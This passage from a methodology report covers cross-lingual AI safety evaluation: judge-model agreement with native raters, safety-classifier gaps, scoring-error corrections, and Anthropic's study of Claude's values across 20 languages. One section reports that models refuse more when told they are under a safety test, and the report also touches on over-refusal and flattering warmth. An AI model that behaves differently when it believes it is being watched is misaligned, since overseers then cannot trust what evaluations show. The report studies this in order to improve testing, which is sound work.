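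Several models reached rates above 70% on dangerous topics in these languages. Guessing cannot explain rates that high, but the wording of the fixed replies might. If the agreeing reply uses words that are more common in Lao, a model will score it higher whatever the user says. The researchers could check this by putting the same two replies after a prompt that expresses no opinion. If the agreeing reply still scored higher, its wording would be responsible.

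Programs translated the prompts and replies, and two bilingual volunteers per language judged whether the translations kept the original meaning. The volunteers agreed with each other 90.2% of the time, but this rate doesn't measure how many translations were good.

### Telling models that they are being tested

A model may be more careful when a prompt looks like a test. If this effect varied by language, it would distort comparisons between languages. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, studied the effect in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and English. They gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests, each with five openings. In one opening, they told the model only that it was a helpful assistant. In another, they added that the conversation was a formal safety test.

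| Requests | Rise in refusals, Indian languages | Rise in refusals, English |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 14.4 points | 10.6 points |
| Harmless | 4.5 points | 1.1 points |

With the test announcement, the models refused harmful requests about equally often in English and in the Indian languages. The announcement raised refusals more in the Indian languages, which implies that without it the models refused about four points less often in those languages than in English. A test that models recognise could therefore hide a real gap between languages, and it could also exaggerate over-refusal in Hindi.

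Part of the effect may come from mentioning safety. Two of the other openings said that the company logged replies, but only one added that a safety team would review them. That addition raised refusals of harmful requests by 4.6 points, although it did not mention a test. A model might reasonably take it as a hint to be strict. The experiment also does not show whether models can recognise a test in Hindi when nobody announces it.

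Claude Opus translated the harmful requests, another program translated the harmless ones, and native speakers checked only a small sample in each language. Translation problems matter less here than in most of the other studies because each Hindi request was identical with and without the announcement. A bad translation therefore cannot by itself explain why refusals rose. It could still affect the comparison with English, for example if the Hindi requests were more ambiguous and left the models more room to change their response.

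## Scoring replies in many languages

If the job-abroad study produced 2,000 replies in Hindi, a Hindi speaker would need about 67 hours to read them at two minutes each. A judge model could finish in minutes, but a researcher who knows no Hindi could not easily tell how many replies it had misjudged.

### Ways to score a reply

The table includes trained safety classifiers, models that only label text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard and the other safety filters mentioned earlier are examples.

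| Scorer | Main cost | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Native raters | Pay and time, with few candidates in some languages | Differences in strictness between the raters for each language |
| Judge model reading the original | Checking the judge in each language | Errors that are more common in some languages |
| Judge model reading an English translation | An extra step with its own errors | Changes of tone, and replies in the wrong language |
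| Trained safety classifier | Usually the least per reply | Harms missing from its training data |

Native raters are the best standard available, but where they live can affect their ratings. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test in ten languages by government AI safety institutes and similar bodies, each of which rated replies in one to three of the languages. The Canadian team judged Cantonese replies by Canadian law, under which the copyright on T.S. Eliot's poems has expired, so a request to copy *The Waste Land*, meant to test copyright protection, was harmless. Raters in a country with longer copyright terms could reasonably have marked the same reply unacceptable.

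Translating replies into English lets one judge work in its strongest language. Some evidence suggests that translation usually preserves whether a text is harmful. In *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), people labelled English sentences and their translations into 16 languages as harmful or safe. Agreement between the majority labels for the two versions was 0.94, where 1 is perfect. But these translations were from English into widely spoken languages, and the editors of the Hausa safety data found that machine translation softened harmful wording. Translation also removes evidence of some errors. If a model answers a Cantonese question in Mandarin, the English version may look normal.

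### Agreement between judge models and native raters

Two scorers who label nearly everything "safe" will mostly agree by luck. Many studies therefore report kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

To check the GPT-4o labels in IndicSafe, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had 18 bilingual annotators label 3,000 replies. Agreement between GPT-4o and the annotators, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. Kappa among the annotators was 0.67, so in Hindi GPT-4o agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

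Kappa doesn't show which way a judge errs. When Pattnayak and Chowdhuri examined 400 replies, they found 33 unsafe ones that GPT-4o had labelled safe and 15 harmless ones that it had labelled unsafe. The overall error rate of 12% understates how often GPT-4o missed unsafe replies, because most replies were not unsafe. If GPT-4o labelled 18.7% of this sample unsafe, as it did in the whole study, it flagged about 75 replies, 60 of them correctly. It would then have caught 60 of 93 unsafe replies, or about 65%. The instructions may explain part of the disagreement between GPT-4o and the annotators. Annotators were told to choose "unsafe" if a reply seemed 60/40 unsafe, but the judge's published prompt doesn't include this rule.

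In the institutes' joint test, the judge and the human raters disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including Kiswahili, they disagreed on 5% or fewer. A shortage of training text cannot fully explain these disagreements, since Japanese has far more training text than Kiswahili. Differences between the rating teams may have contributed, and the Cantonese test used only some of the prompts.

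The judge and the human rater disagreed most often about replies that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. One user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test required and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the reply because of the warning, while the human rater thought the detail encouraged the user to run the test. A judge with this weakness will make a model look safest in the language where the model most often adds a warning before helping.

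Telling a refusal from compliance is easier. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested whether models would write misinformation, and its three judge models typically matched human labels more than 85% of the time. Agreement was lower and more variable in Igbo.

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) reports a much lower figure, a kappa of about 0.3, but for a different measure, which uses no human ratings. It is how consistently each of five judge models scored the same correct answers in different languages. The study covered five tasks and 25 languages in all.

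Kappa is a poor measure of consistency in this experiment because a good judge should mark every answer as correct. On a set of reading questions, GPT-3.5 did so 97.7% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.14. Because nearly all its labels were the same, chance agreement between two languages was 95.4%, and the kappa implies actual agreement of about 96.1%. On a set of summaries, GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, but accepted only 65.6% of the reference summaries. Its verdicts in two languages matched 79% of the time, less often than GPT-3.5's on the reading questions. Fu and Liu's comparison of scoring formats is more useful. Judges were generally more consistent across languages when they answered yes or no than when they gave a grade from 1 to 5.

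Researchers often don't check judge models against human labels in the languages where they most need to. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used judge models outside English or in several languages. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. In one paper, researchers built a judge for conversations in five languages but checked it against human ratings only in English. Most of the judges in all these studies date from 2024 or earlier. Current models may well do better, but researchers would still have to measure the improvement in each language.

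### Subtle harm

*RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could grade harmful text in 28 languages. Native speakers adapted about 1,000 toxic English prompts into each of the other languages. For most languages, they also added 50 to 100 prompts that depended on local culture, had no swear words and were hard to translate. For example, a question about a monarch's role could lead to a reply that offends some Thai readers.

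People and ten models then graded the text for eight kinds of harm. The models recognised violence, sexual content and insults fairly well, but were much worse at bias, attacks on someone's identity, and microaggressions, which are small slights against members of a group. The human raters agreed about equally well on all of these, so the subtle cases were not simply a matter of opinion. The models also tended to choose either "none" or the most severe grade, and missed text that was harmful only in context.

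Raw accuracy hid much of this weakness. Llama Guard matched the human grades more often than any other language model in the test, but came almost last on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. If 90 of 100 texts contain no microaggression, a model that always answers "none" is right 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

De Wynter and colleagues ran these tests in May 2024, and several of the models were not designed for languages other than English. Their method is still a useful warning for the job-abroad study, because a reply that gently tells a daughter to give up her career contains no word that a crude scorer would flag.

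### Language coverage and training data

PolyGuard, a classifier from Kumar and colleagues, covers 17 languages, and Qwen3Guard covers 119. A reader can't tell from these counts whether the examples resemble what speakers of those languages write.

Kumar and colleagues used several models to label the English originals of PolyGuard's machine-translated training examples, then copied the labels to every translation. GPT-4o alone labelled the remaining examples, which came from real conversations. People checked 50 items per language, and their agreement on what was harmful was only 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Copying labels takes little work and is usually sound, but a classifier can't learn from the copied labels about harms that never appear in the English set.

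PolyGuard's test set is also translated, so classifiers can look equally good in every language on it. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports F1 scores for the replies in this test. F1 falls when a classifier misses harm or raises false alarms. The largest Qwen3Guard model scored 78.9 in English and 77.5 in Arabic, while WildGuard, an older classifier, scored 74.5 in English and 44.4 in Arabic. By these figures, Qwen3Guard had almost eliminated the gap between the two languages.

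In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) got a very different result with text that native speakers had written or checked. They used hateful statements without slurs or swear words, and harmless statements that looked hateful, such as an insult quoted to condemn it. The table shows the percentage of each kind that two classifiers got wrong.

| Language | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged |
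|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.7 | 60.7 | 8.6 | 26.2 |
| Spanish | 4.3 | 63.5 | 9.3 | 30.5 |
| Arabic | 15.9 | 69.0 | 63.4 | 28.7 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 40.0 | 56.7 | 77.1 | 19.9 |

Both classifiers flagged fewer harmless statements in romanised Hindi than in English. They also missed the most hate in Hindi, so a researcher who looked only at false alarms would wrongly conclude that they treated Hindi speakers best. PolyGuard had this problem even though its training languages include both Arabic and Hindi.

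The false-alarm rates would be much lower on ordinary messages, since the test statements were chosen to be confusing. Both classifiers are built to judge chatbot requests and replies rather than hate speech, and the statements differed between languages. Sabadin and colleagues also have ties to a company that develops detection systems. Still, native annotators could tell hateful statements from harmless ones well in Arabic and Hindi, so the text was not too ambiguous to classify.

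Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which users can count as either safe or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) calculates its average scores from whichever choice worked better on each benchmark. A researcher scoring new replies can't tell which choice works better, because the correct labels are unknown. The researcher therefore has to choose before scoring and keep the same choice for every language.

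A language may need different classifiers in different places. Chu and colleagues note that a Chinese word meaning "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan often means "wife" elsewhere. After training on about 16,000 Taiwanese examples, their classifier had a false-alarm rate about 95% lower than the strongest alternative's, but the test text came from the same collection as the training examples.

### How scoring errors imitate differences in behaviour

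Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe replies 5% of the time in both English and Hindi. The judge flags 90% of the unsafe replies in English but only 60% in Hindi. If it flags no safe replies, the measured rates are 0.9 × 5% = 4.5% in English and 0.6 × 5% = 3% in Hindi. The chatbot appears a third safer in Hindi, although its true rate of unsafe replies is the same in both languages.

False alarms can reverse the result:

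| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 5% | 5% |
| Unsafe replies caught | 90% | 60% |
| Measured rate without false alarms | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Safe replies wrongly flagged | 1% | 4% |
| Measured rate with false alarms | 5.5% | 6.8% |

Because 95% of the replies are safe, each percentage-point increase in the false alarm rate adds almost a full point to the measured rate of unsafe replies. A ten-point drop in the share of unsafe replies caught lowers it by only half a point. When harm is rare, a small increase in false alarms can change the measured rate more than a large loss of detection.

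For *Aya Model* (2024), developers translated harmless English prompts into other languages and scored them automatically for toxicity. The share scored as toxic was about five percentage points higher in German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese. The test included no chatbot replies, so the difference could come only from the translation or the scorer. Scoring errors could also affect Gaikwad's comparison of English with five other languages, where a false-alarm rate of about 9% outside English would be enough to produce the entire gap in unsafe replies. The same risk applies to Anthropic's study of real conversations, in which Claude labelled the values in its own replies.

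Scoring errors may also explain much of IndicSafe's low agreement across languages. If errors were independent and occurred at GPT-4o's rate of 12%, a chatbot that behaved identically in all 12 languages would get 12 correct labels only 22% of the time (0.88¹²). The errors are probably not independent, though, because some prompts are hard to judge in any language.

### Checking and correcting the scores

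A researcher can measure these errors by having native speakers label a sample of replies in every language. Two people should label each reply without seeing the judge's verdict, then discuss their disagreements. It also helps to have bilingual raters from each language team label the same 50 English replies. If the Japanese team rejects 15 of them and the French team rejects 5, part of any difference between the Japanese and French results comes from the raters.

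A random sample is inefficient when unsafe replies are rare. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that it takes about 200 cases per language to detect an error rate of 20% in one language when the rate is 10% in the others. If 5% of replies are unsafe, raters would have to read about 4,000 to find 200 unsafe ones. They can read fewer if the sample is drawn separately from the replies that the judge flagged and those it did not.

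Suppose that the judge flags 300 of 10,000 Hindi replies. Raters read 100 of the flagged replies and find all of them unsafe. They also read 500 of the 9,700 unflagged replies and find ten unsafe, or 2%. The corrected rate is

3% × 100% + 97% × 2% = 4.9%.

The judge had put the unsafe rate at 3%. With only ten missed cases in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 6.5%, and the researcher should report that range. Based on the same labels, the judge caught about 300 of 494 unsafe replies, or 61%, and the raters found no false alarms among the flagged replies they read.

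If the error rates are already known from a comparable sample, a formula gives the correction:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For Hindi in the last table, the corrected rate is (6.8 − 4) ÷ (60 − 4) = 5%. The formula is unreliable when a scorer flags safe and unsafe replies at nearly the same rate, and the researcher then needs a different scorer. On the romanised Hindi statements, Qwen3Guard flagged 22.9% of the hateful ones and 19.9% of the harmless ones. The denominator would be three percentage points, so an error of one point in the measured rate would move the corrected rate by 33 points.

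The error rates also depend on the model being tested. A judge that overlooks harm after a warning will miss more harm in replies from a chatbot that often writes warnings, so the sample should include replies from every model. A new judge or scoring prompt also needs to be checked. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) varies both together because a prompt that helps one judge may not help another.

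Researchers need to count replies in the wrong language separately. In the institutes' test, models mixed languages in replies to prompts in every language except English and French. One reply to a Telugu question about a man in Yokohama switched to English and explained where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for cases that fitted neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable".

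How a researcher counts replies in the wrong language can change the result. If 100 of 1,000 Hindi prompts get harmless replies in the wrong language and 45 of the other 900 replies are unsafe, the unsafe rate is 4.5% of all replies but 5% of replies in the right language. Reporting the number of total, wrong-language and unsafe replies lets readers calculate either rate. An unsafe reply in the wrong language should still count as unsafe, since the user may understand it. For mixed-language prompts, bilingual speakers should decide which reply languages are acceptable before scoring starts, or a good Hinglish answer may count as an error.

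## Comparing languages in real conversations

In real conversations, users choose both the language and the question, so researchers have to separate the effects of the two afterwards. The largest published attempt appears to be Anthropic's July 2026 study of the values Claude expresses in 20 languages.

### From conversations to four axes

The 309,815 conversations came from two weeks in May 2026, according to *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, The Decoder's news report on the study. All involved subjective tasks, such as advising on whether to take a new job. The three models were Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

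The list of values came from *Values in the Wild* (2025), Anthropic's earlier analysis of 700,000 conversations, which identified 3,307 values in Claude's replies. The researchers grouped these by hand into 339. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation, producing about 105 million labels. Claude also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

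Comparing 20 languages on 339 separate values would be unwieldy, so the researchers looked for values that tend to appear together and used them to define four axes. One axis runs from warmth to rigour, because warm replies are often also encouraging and positive, and less often rigorous or accurate. Each conversation's position on this axis depends on which group of values Claude expressed more. If Claude encouraged the person with the job offer abroad but also corrected their estimate of living costs, the conversation would lie somewhere in the middle.

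| One end | Languages leaning this way | Other end | Languages leaning this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference (accommodation, adaptability) | Arabic | Caution (harm reduction, responsible guidance) | English |
| Warmth (encouragement, positivity) | Hindi, Arabic | Rigour (accuracy, transparency) | English, Russian |
| Depth (nuance, critical thinking) | English | Brevity (compliance, accommodation) | Arabic |
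| Candour (honesty, intellectual humility) | Dutch | Execution (optimisation, focus on results) | Indonesian |

Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it used polite language, joked and praised the user's ideas. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. It was most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic. The languages differed more in warmth and candour than in caution, the value closest to safety.

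All these positions are relative to the average conversation in the sample. Claude leans towards caution, rigour and depth in English, so a study that tested it only in English would probably overstate these traits for most of the other languages.

"Accommodation" is among the main values for both deference and brevity, so the two results for Arabic may partly come from the same labels. The ends of an axis are also not always opposites. The Decoder notes that depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candour and execution.

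### The size of the differences

Anthropic describes the differences between models as small compared with the variation between conversations. Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 was 0.24 towards caution, a gap of 0.38. If positions follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models did not differ. If Hindi and Russian differed that much in warmth, many Russian conversations would still be warmer than many Hindi ones.

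Statistical significance is a poor guide to importance here. With about 15,500 conversations per language, even a gap of 0.03 standard deviations, which few users would notice, would be significant if the conversations were independent.

The four axes together capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values. According to The Decoder, this is 15% of the variation that remained after the adjustment for task, topic and users' values. Language does not necessarily explain all of that 15%. If it accounted for 4% of the variation along each axis (an invented figure), it would account for 4% of 15%, or 0.6%, of the remaining variation in values through these axes. The other 85% could contain further differences between languages, because the researchers chose the axes to summarise how conversations differ overall, not specifically by language.

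### What the adjustment leaves out

People who write in different languages ask for different things. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* reports that about 7% of English conversations in WildChat were classed as dialogue, notably more than in other languages. Comparing conversations about the same topic removes the false gaps between languages that such differences create.

The adjustment cannot remove differences within a topic. Among people who want feedback on a business plan, the Hindi speakers may more often be students with a first idea, while the Russian speakers may more often be accountants preparing a plan for a bank. They may live in countries with different rules for small businesses. They may also phrase their requests differently, with one writing "I've dreamed of this for years" and the other "find the mistakes". A good adviser would answer these people differently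 even if they all wrote in English. Anthropic names age, profession and region as possible influences it has not yet studied.

hilaryan (2026), in *One Model, Many Personalities*, an essay by a product manager who builds multilingual AI products, therefore goes too far in concluding that the differences can't come from people asking different things. The controls only make that explanation less likely.

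In long conversations, adjusting for users' values can remove some of the difference that the researchers wanted to measure, because Claude's replies may have influenced those values. For example, if Claude's warm first reply in Hindi makes the user friendlier, the user's friendliness is partly a result of Claude's behaviour.

The labels may also be biased, since the labeller, Sonnet 4.6, was one of the models studied. The Decoder reports that Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out remaining bias. The translation test should detect whether the labeller rates any text as warmer when it is in Hindi, but it could miss errors in labelling replies that Claude wrote in Hindi itself. For example, such a reply may open with a routine compliment that a translator would not add when translating an English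 reply, and the labeller may count it as real encouragement.

The study sampled each language equally, so it provides no evidence of how common each language is. An average over all its conversations would give Dutch as much weight as English, so it would not describe the typical user's experience. The comparison has no separate group for mixed-language conversations. If some Hinglish conversations count as Hindi and others as English, the gap between the two languages may look smaller than it would between people who use only one of them.

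### Refusals, harm and user outcomes in other logs

No published log study appears to compare how often a model refuses, gives harmful help or gives bad advice in different languages, so very little is known about how safety behaviour varies by language in real use. Anthropic's caution axis cannot fill this gap because the sample contains only subjective tasks, and a cautious reply may be a useful warning about a medicine or an unnecessary one about a recipe.

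Several studies have measured Claude's behavior in real conversations, but not by language. *Values in the Wild* found that Claude strongly resisted the user in 3.0% of conversations, mostly when the task was likely to break Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that users asked for personal guidance in about 6% of a million conversations, and measured how often Claude praised or validated them too much on each topic. Measuring this by language could help show whether the extra warmth in Hindi is politeness or flattery.

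Zhao and colleagues published toxicity rates for WildChat from two automatic detectors. One flagged 8.12% of users' messages, the other flagged 6.05%, and both flagged 3.73%. They agreed on only about a third of the messages that either one flagged, so a ranking of languages by toxicity could depend heavily on the choice of detector. The rates are mainly useful for studying what users write, since a model can answer a toxic message well.

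Researchers often remove non-English conversations before analyzing a dataset. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of conversations that go wrong without an obvious error, began with the 478,498 English transcripts in WildChat and left out the other 54% of the dataset. It also excluded conversations that ended in an immediate refusal, so even its English results provide little evidence about refusals.

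In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) developed a method that could be used for each language separately. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model sometimes refuses one prompt and answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared such cases in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M to estimate how a refusal affects the chance that the user sends another message. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and log with enough data, a refusal lowered that chance by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other 6 showed no clear effect.

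A model needed at least 4,000 English conversations to qualify. With enough data, making the same comparison separately in Hindi and English would show whether refusals drive away more users in one language than in the other. But a user who sends another message isn't necessarily satisfied. Kireyev attributes one apparent increase after refusals to users who kept retrying the same request. A Hindi speaker who repeats a refused question in English would also count as having stayed.

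Complaints are also hard to compare across languages. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) tested programs that look for dissatisfied users in ChatGPT logs. Comparing a user's message with their previous one helped in English, partly because unhappy users tend to repeat a request, but the advantage disappeared in Polish and Spanish. This may be because there was less data in those languages, but a company that used the English method everywhere could mistake undetected complaints for satisfaction.

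Asking users directly would avoid that problem. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* used an AI interviewer to ask people in 70 languages about their hopes and worries. Anthropic suggests using the same tool to ask users about their trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions, then relating the answers to the values Claude expressed. People who accept an interview with an AI may be happier with AI than those who decline, and this difference could vary by language.

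Outside researchers could also study refusals through Anthropic's pilot, which uses a tool called Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio). The Stanford and Oxford groups each had a sample of about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). A fixed-answer question such as "Did the assistant refuse?" would give a count of refusals for each language.

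According to the appendix, Claude will name a problem even when nothing went wrong if the question requires one for every conversation, so the options should include "none". The tool's published accuracy figures cover only topics, and nobody had validated its judgments of model behaviour in that work. The tool drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and Anthropic plans to raise these minimums. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a language with 0.1% of traffic would have 250, and a refusal rate of 3% would mean seven or eight refusals. The tool might well suppress a count that small.

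### Defect or suitable adaptation

Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask Claude for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and who may come away with different impressions of its quality. Anthropic leaves open whether this is a fault. Claude may be following the norms of each language, or its training may have worked less well in languages with less data. The texts may also differ in kind, with professional writing overrepresented in some languages.

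Some press coverage treated the differences mainly as something to fix. The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* quotes The Indian Express, which saw the main point as "addressing hidden biases and language-specific gaps". hilaryan argues that imposing English-style rigour on every language would also be a bias, and arguably a worse one. But hilaryan also thinks some of the variation almost certainly comes from the text that companies happened to collect, which may not reflect how people speak. That is plausible, though Anthropic says it does not yet know which properties of the training data are responsible.

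Separating the manner of the advice from its content helps in comparing replies. Suppose the business plan is for a café with 20 seats that expects 400 customers a day. In Russian, Claude begins by questioning the number of customers, while in Hindi it praises the location first and then questions the number. If both readers redo their calculations, the replies differ only in manner. A Hindi reply that never mentioned the problem would be worse advice by almost any standard.

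Claude seems able to adapt the framing of an answer without changing its substance. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) put 55 items from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, to Claude Sonnet, both as direct questions and as requests for advice. When given the user's cultural context, Claude changed how it framed its answers but not the positions it took. Critics could object that this is too little adaptation, since people in different countries also disagree about substance. That objection doesn't apply to the café example, because the number of seats is the same everywhere.

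Counting values cannot show whether a warmer reply misleads its reader. A Hindi reader may treat opening praise as a courtesy and give it little weight, so a warm reply in Hindi could leave the same impression as a blunt one in Russian. Researchers could test this by giving Hindi and Russian readers replies about the same plan, then asking them to list the plan's problems and estimate its chance of success. If the Hindi readers were consistently more optimistic, the warmth would be misleading them.

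There is also a reason for Claude not to base its style of feedback on language alone. Indians who donated their ChatGPT histories wrote mostly in English, and many people use more than one language with a chatbot. If Claude adapts to the language, the same person could get encouragement one day and criticism the next without asking for either. A user's stated preference, or their response to earlier feedback, is a better guide to what they want.

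### Replaying logged prompts

Sending the same business plan to Claude in both languages would remove the differences between the two users. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, Baluta (2026) used matched prompts to compare Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses in six European languages. Researchers can make the same kind of comparison with questions users have asked by translating logged prompts and running them again.

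Researchers comparing Hindi and English should translate prompts in both directions, as in the crossed design for the job-abroad dilemmas, to separate the effect of the language from the effect of what people asked. They should also rerun the original prompts, since the logged replies may come from an older model.

Translating a prompt may change the result. In *CIVICS*, Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues found that older open models refused more often when statements about sensitive topics were in English or translated. Each prompt therefore also needs a reworded version in its original language.

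A replay that uses only opening messages misses difficult questions that come later in a conversation. If researchers include the history, they also have to translate the original chatbot's replies, and the model under test has to continue from replies it did not write. Researchers can reasonably start with opening messages and analyse a smaller set of full conversations separately.

Researchers should collect several replies to each prompt in each language, because a model's replies vary. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) collected ten replies per question in each language from every model. A judge model consistently rated replies in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew lower than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese.

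To check the judge for language bias, the researchers translated some English replies into Hindi and some Hindi replies into English. The replies originally written in English still scored higher, even in Hindi, so a bias against Hindi text cannot explain the gap. The researchers conclude that the language of a reply has no effect on its score, but this check cannot establish that. Comparing each English reply with its own Hindi translation would measure the effect directly.

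Comparing how often a rare behaviour occurs in two languages requires many prompts. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 1,000 prompts in English and 40 of the same 1,000 in Hindi, with 20 refused only in Hindi and 10 only in English. If language made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven about 10% of the time. With 5,000 prompts and the same proportions, it would do so less than once in 10,000.

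Privacy limits who can run such a study. In Anthropic's pilot, outside researchers received only counts and descriptions of groups of conversations, so they could not have replayed the messages. Anthropic could replay them on its own servers, but hiring Hindi translators would show users' private messages to more people. Machine translation that nobody reads protects users better, but it leaves nobody able to check the translations.

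Public logs offer a partial solution. WildChat's users agreed twice to the collection and release of their chats, although its creators later had to remove more personal information after other researchers alerted them, as *AI Fiction in the Wild* recounts. Researchers could develop the replay on WildChat, where Hindi speakers can check the translations and scores, and then ask a company to run the same procedure on private logs. Anthropic's pilot already does something similar, with each group first trying out its questions on WildChat.

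Even in a table of replies by language and outcome, a reader can sometimes work out a suppressed count by subtracting the other counts from the total. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if the count reveals something about an identifiable person or group. Removing personal details before the replay reduces the risk, but it can also change the question. A message about a job in Dubai and a father in Lucknow may get different advice once it mentions only "a job abroad" and "a parent".
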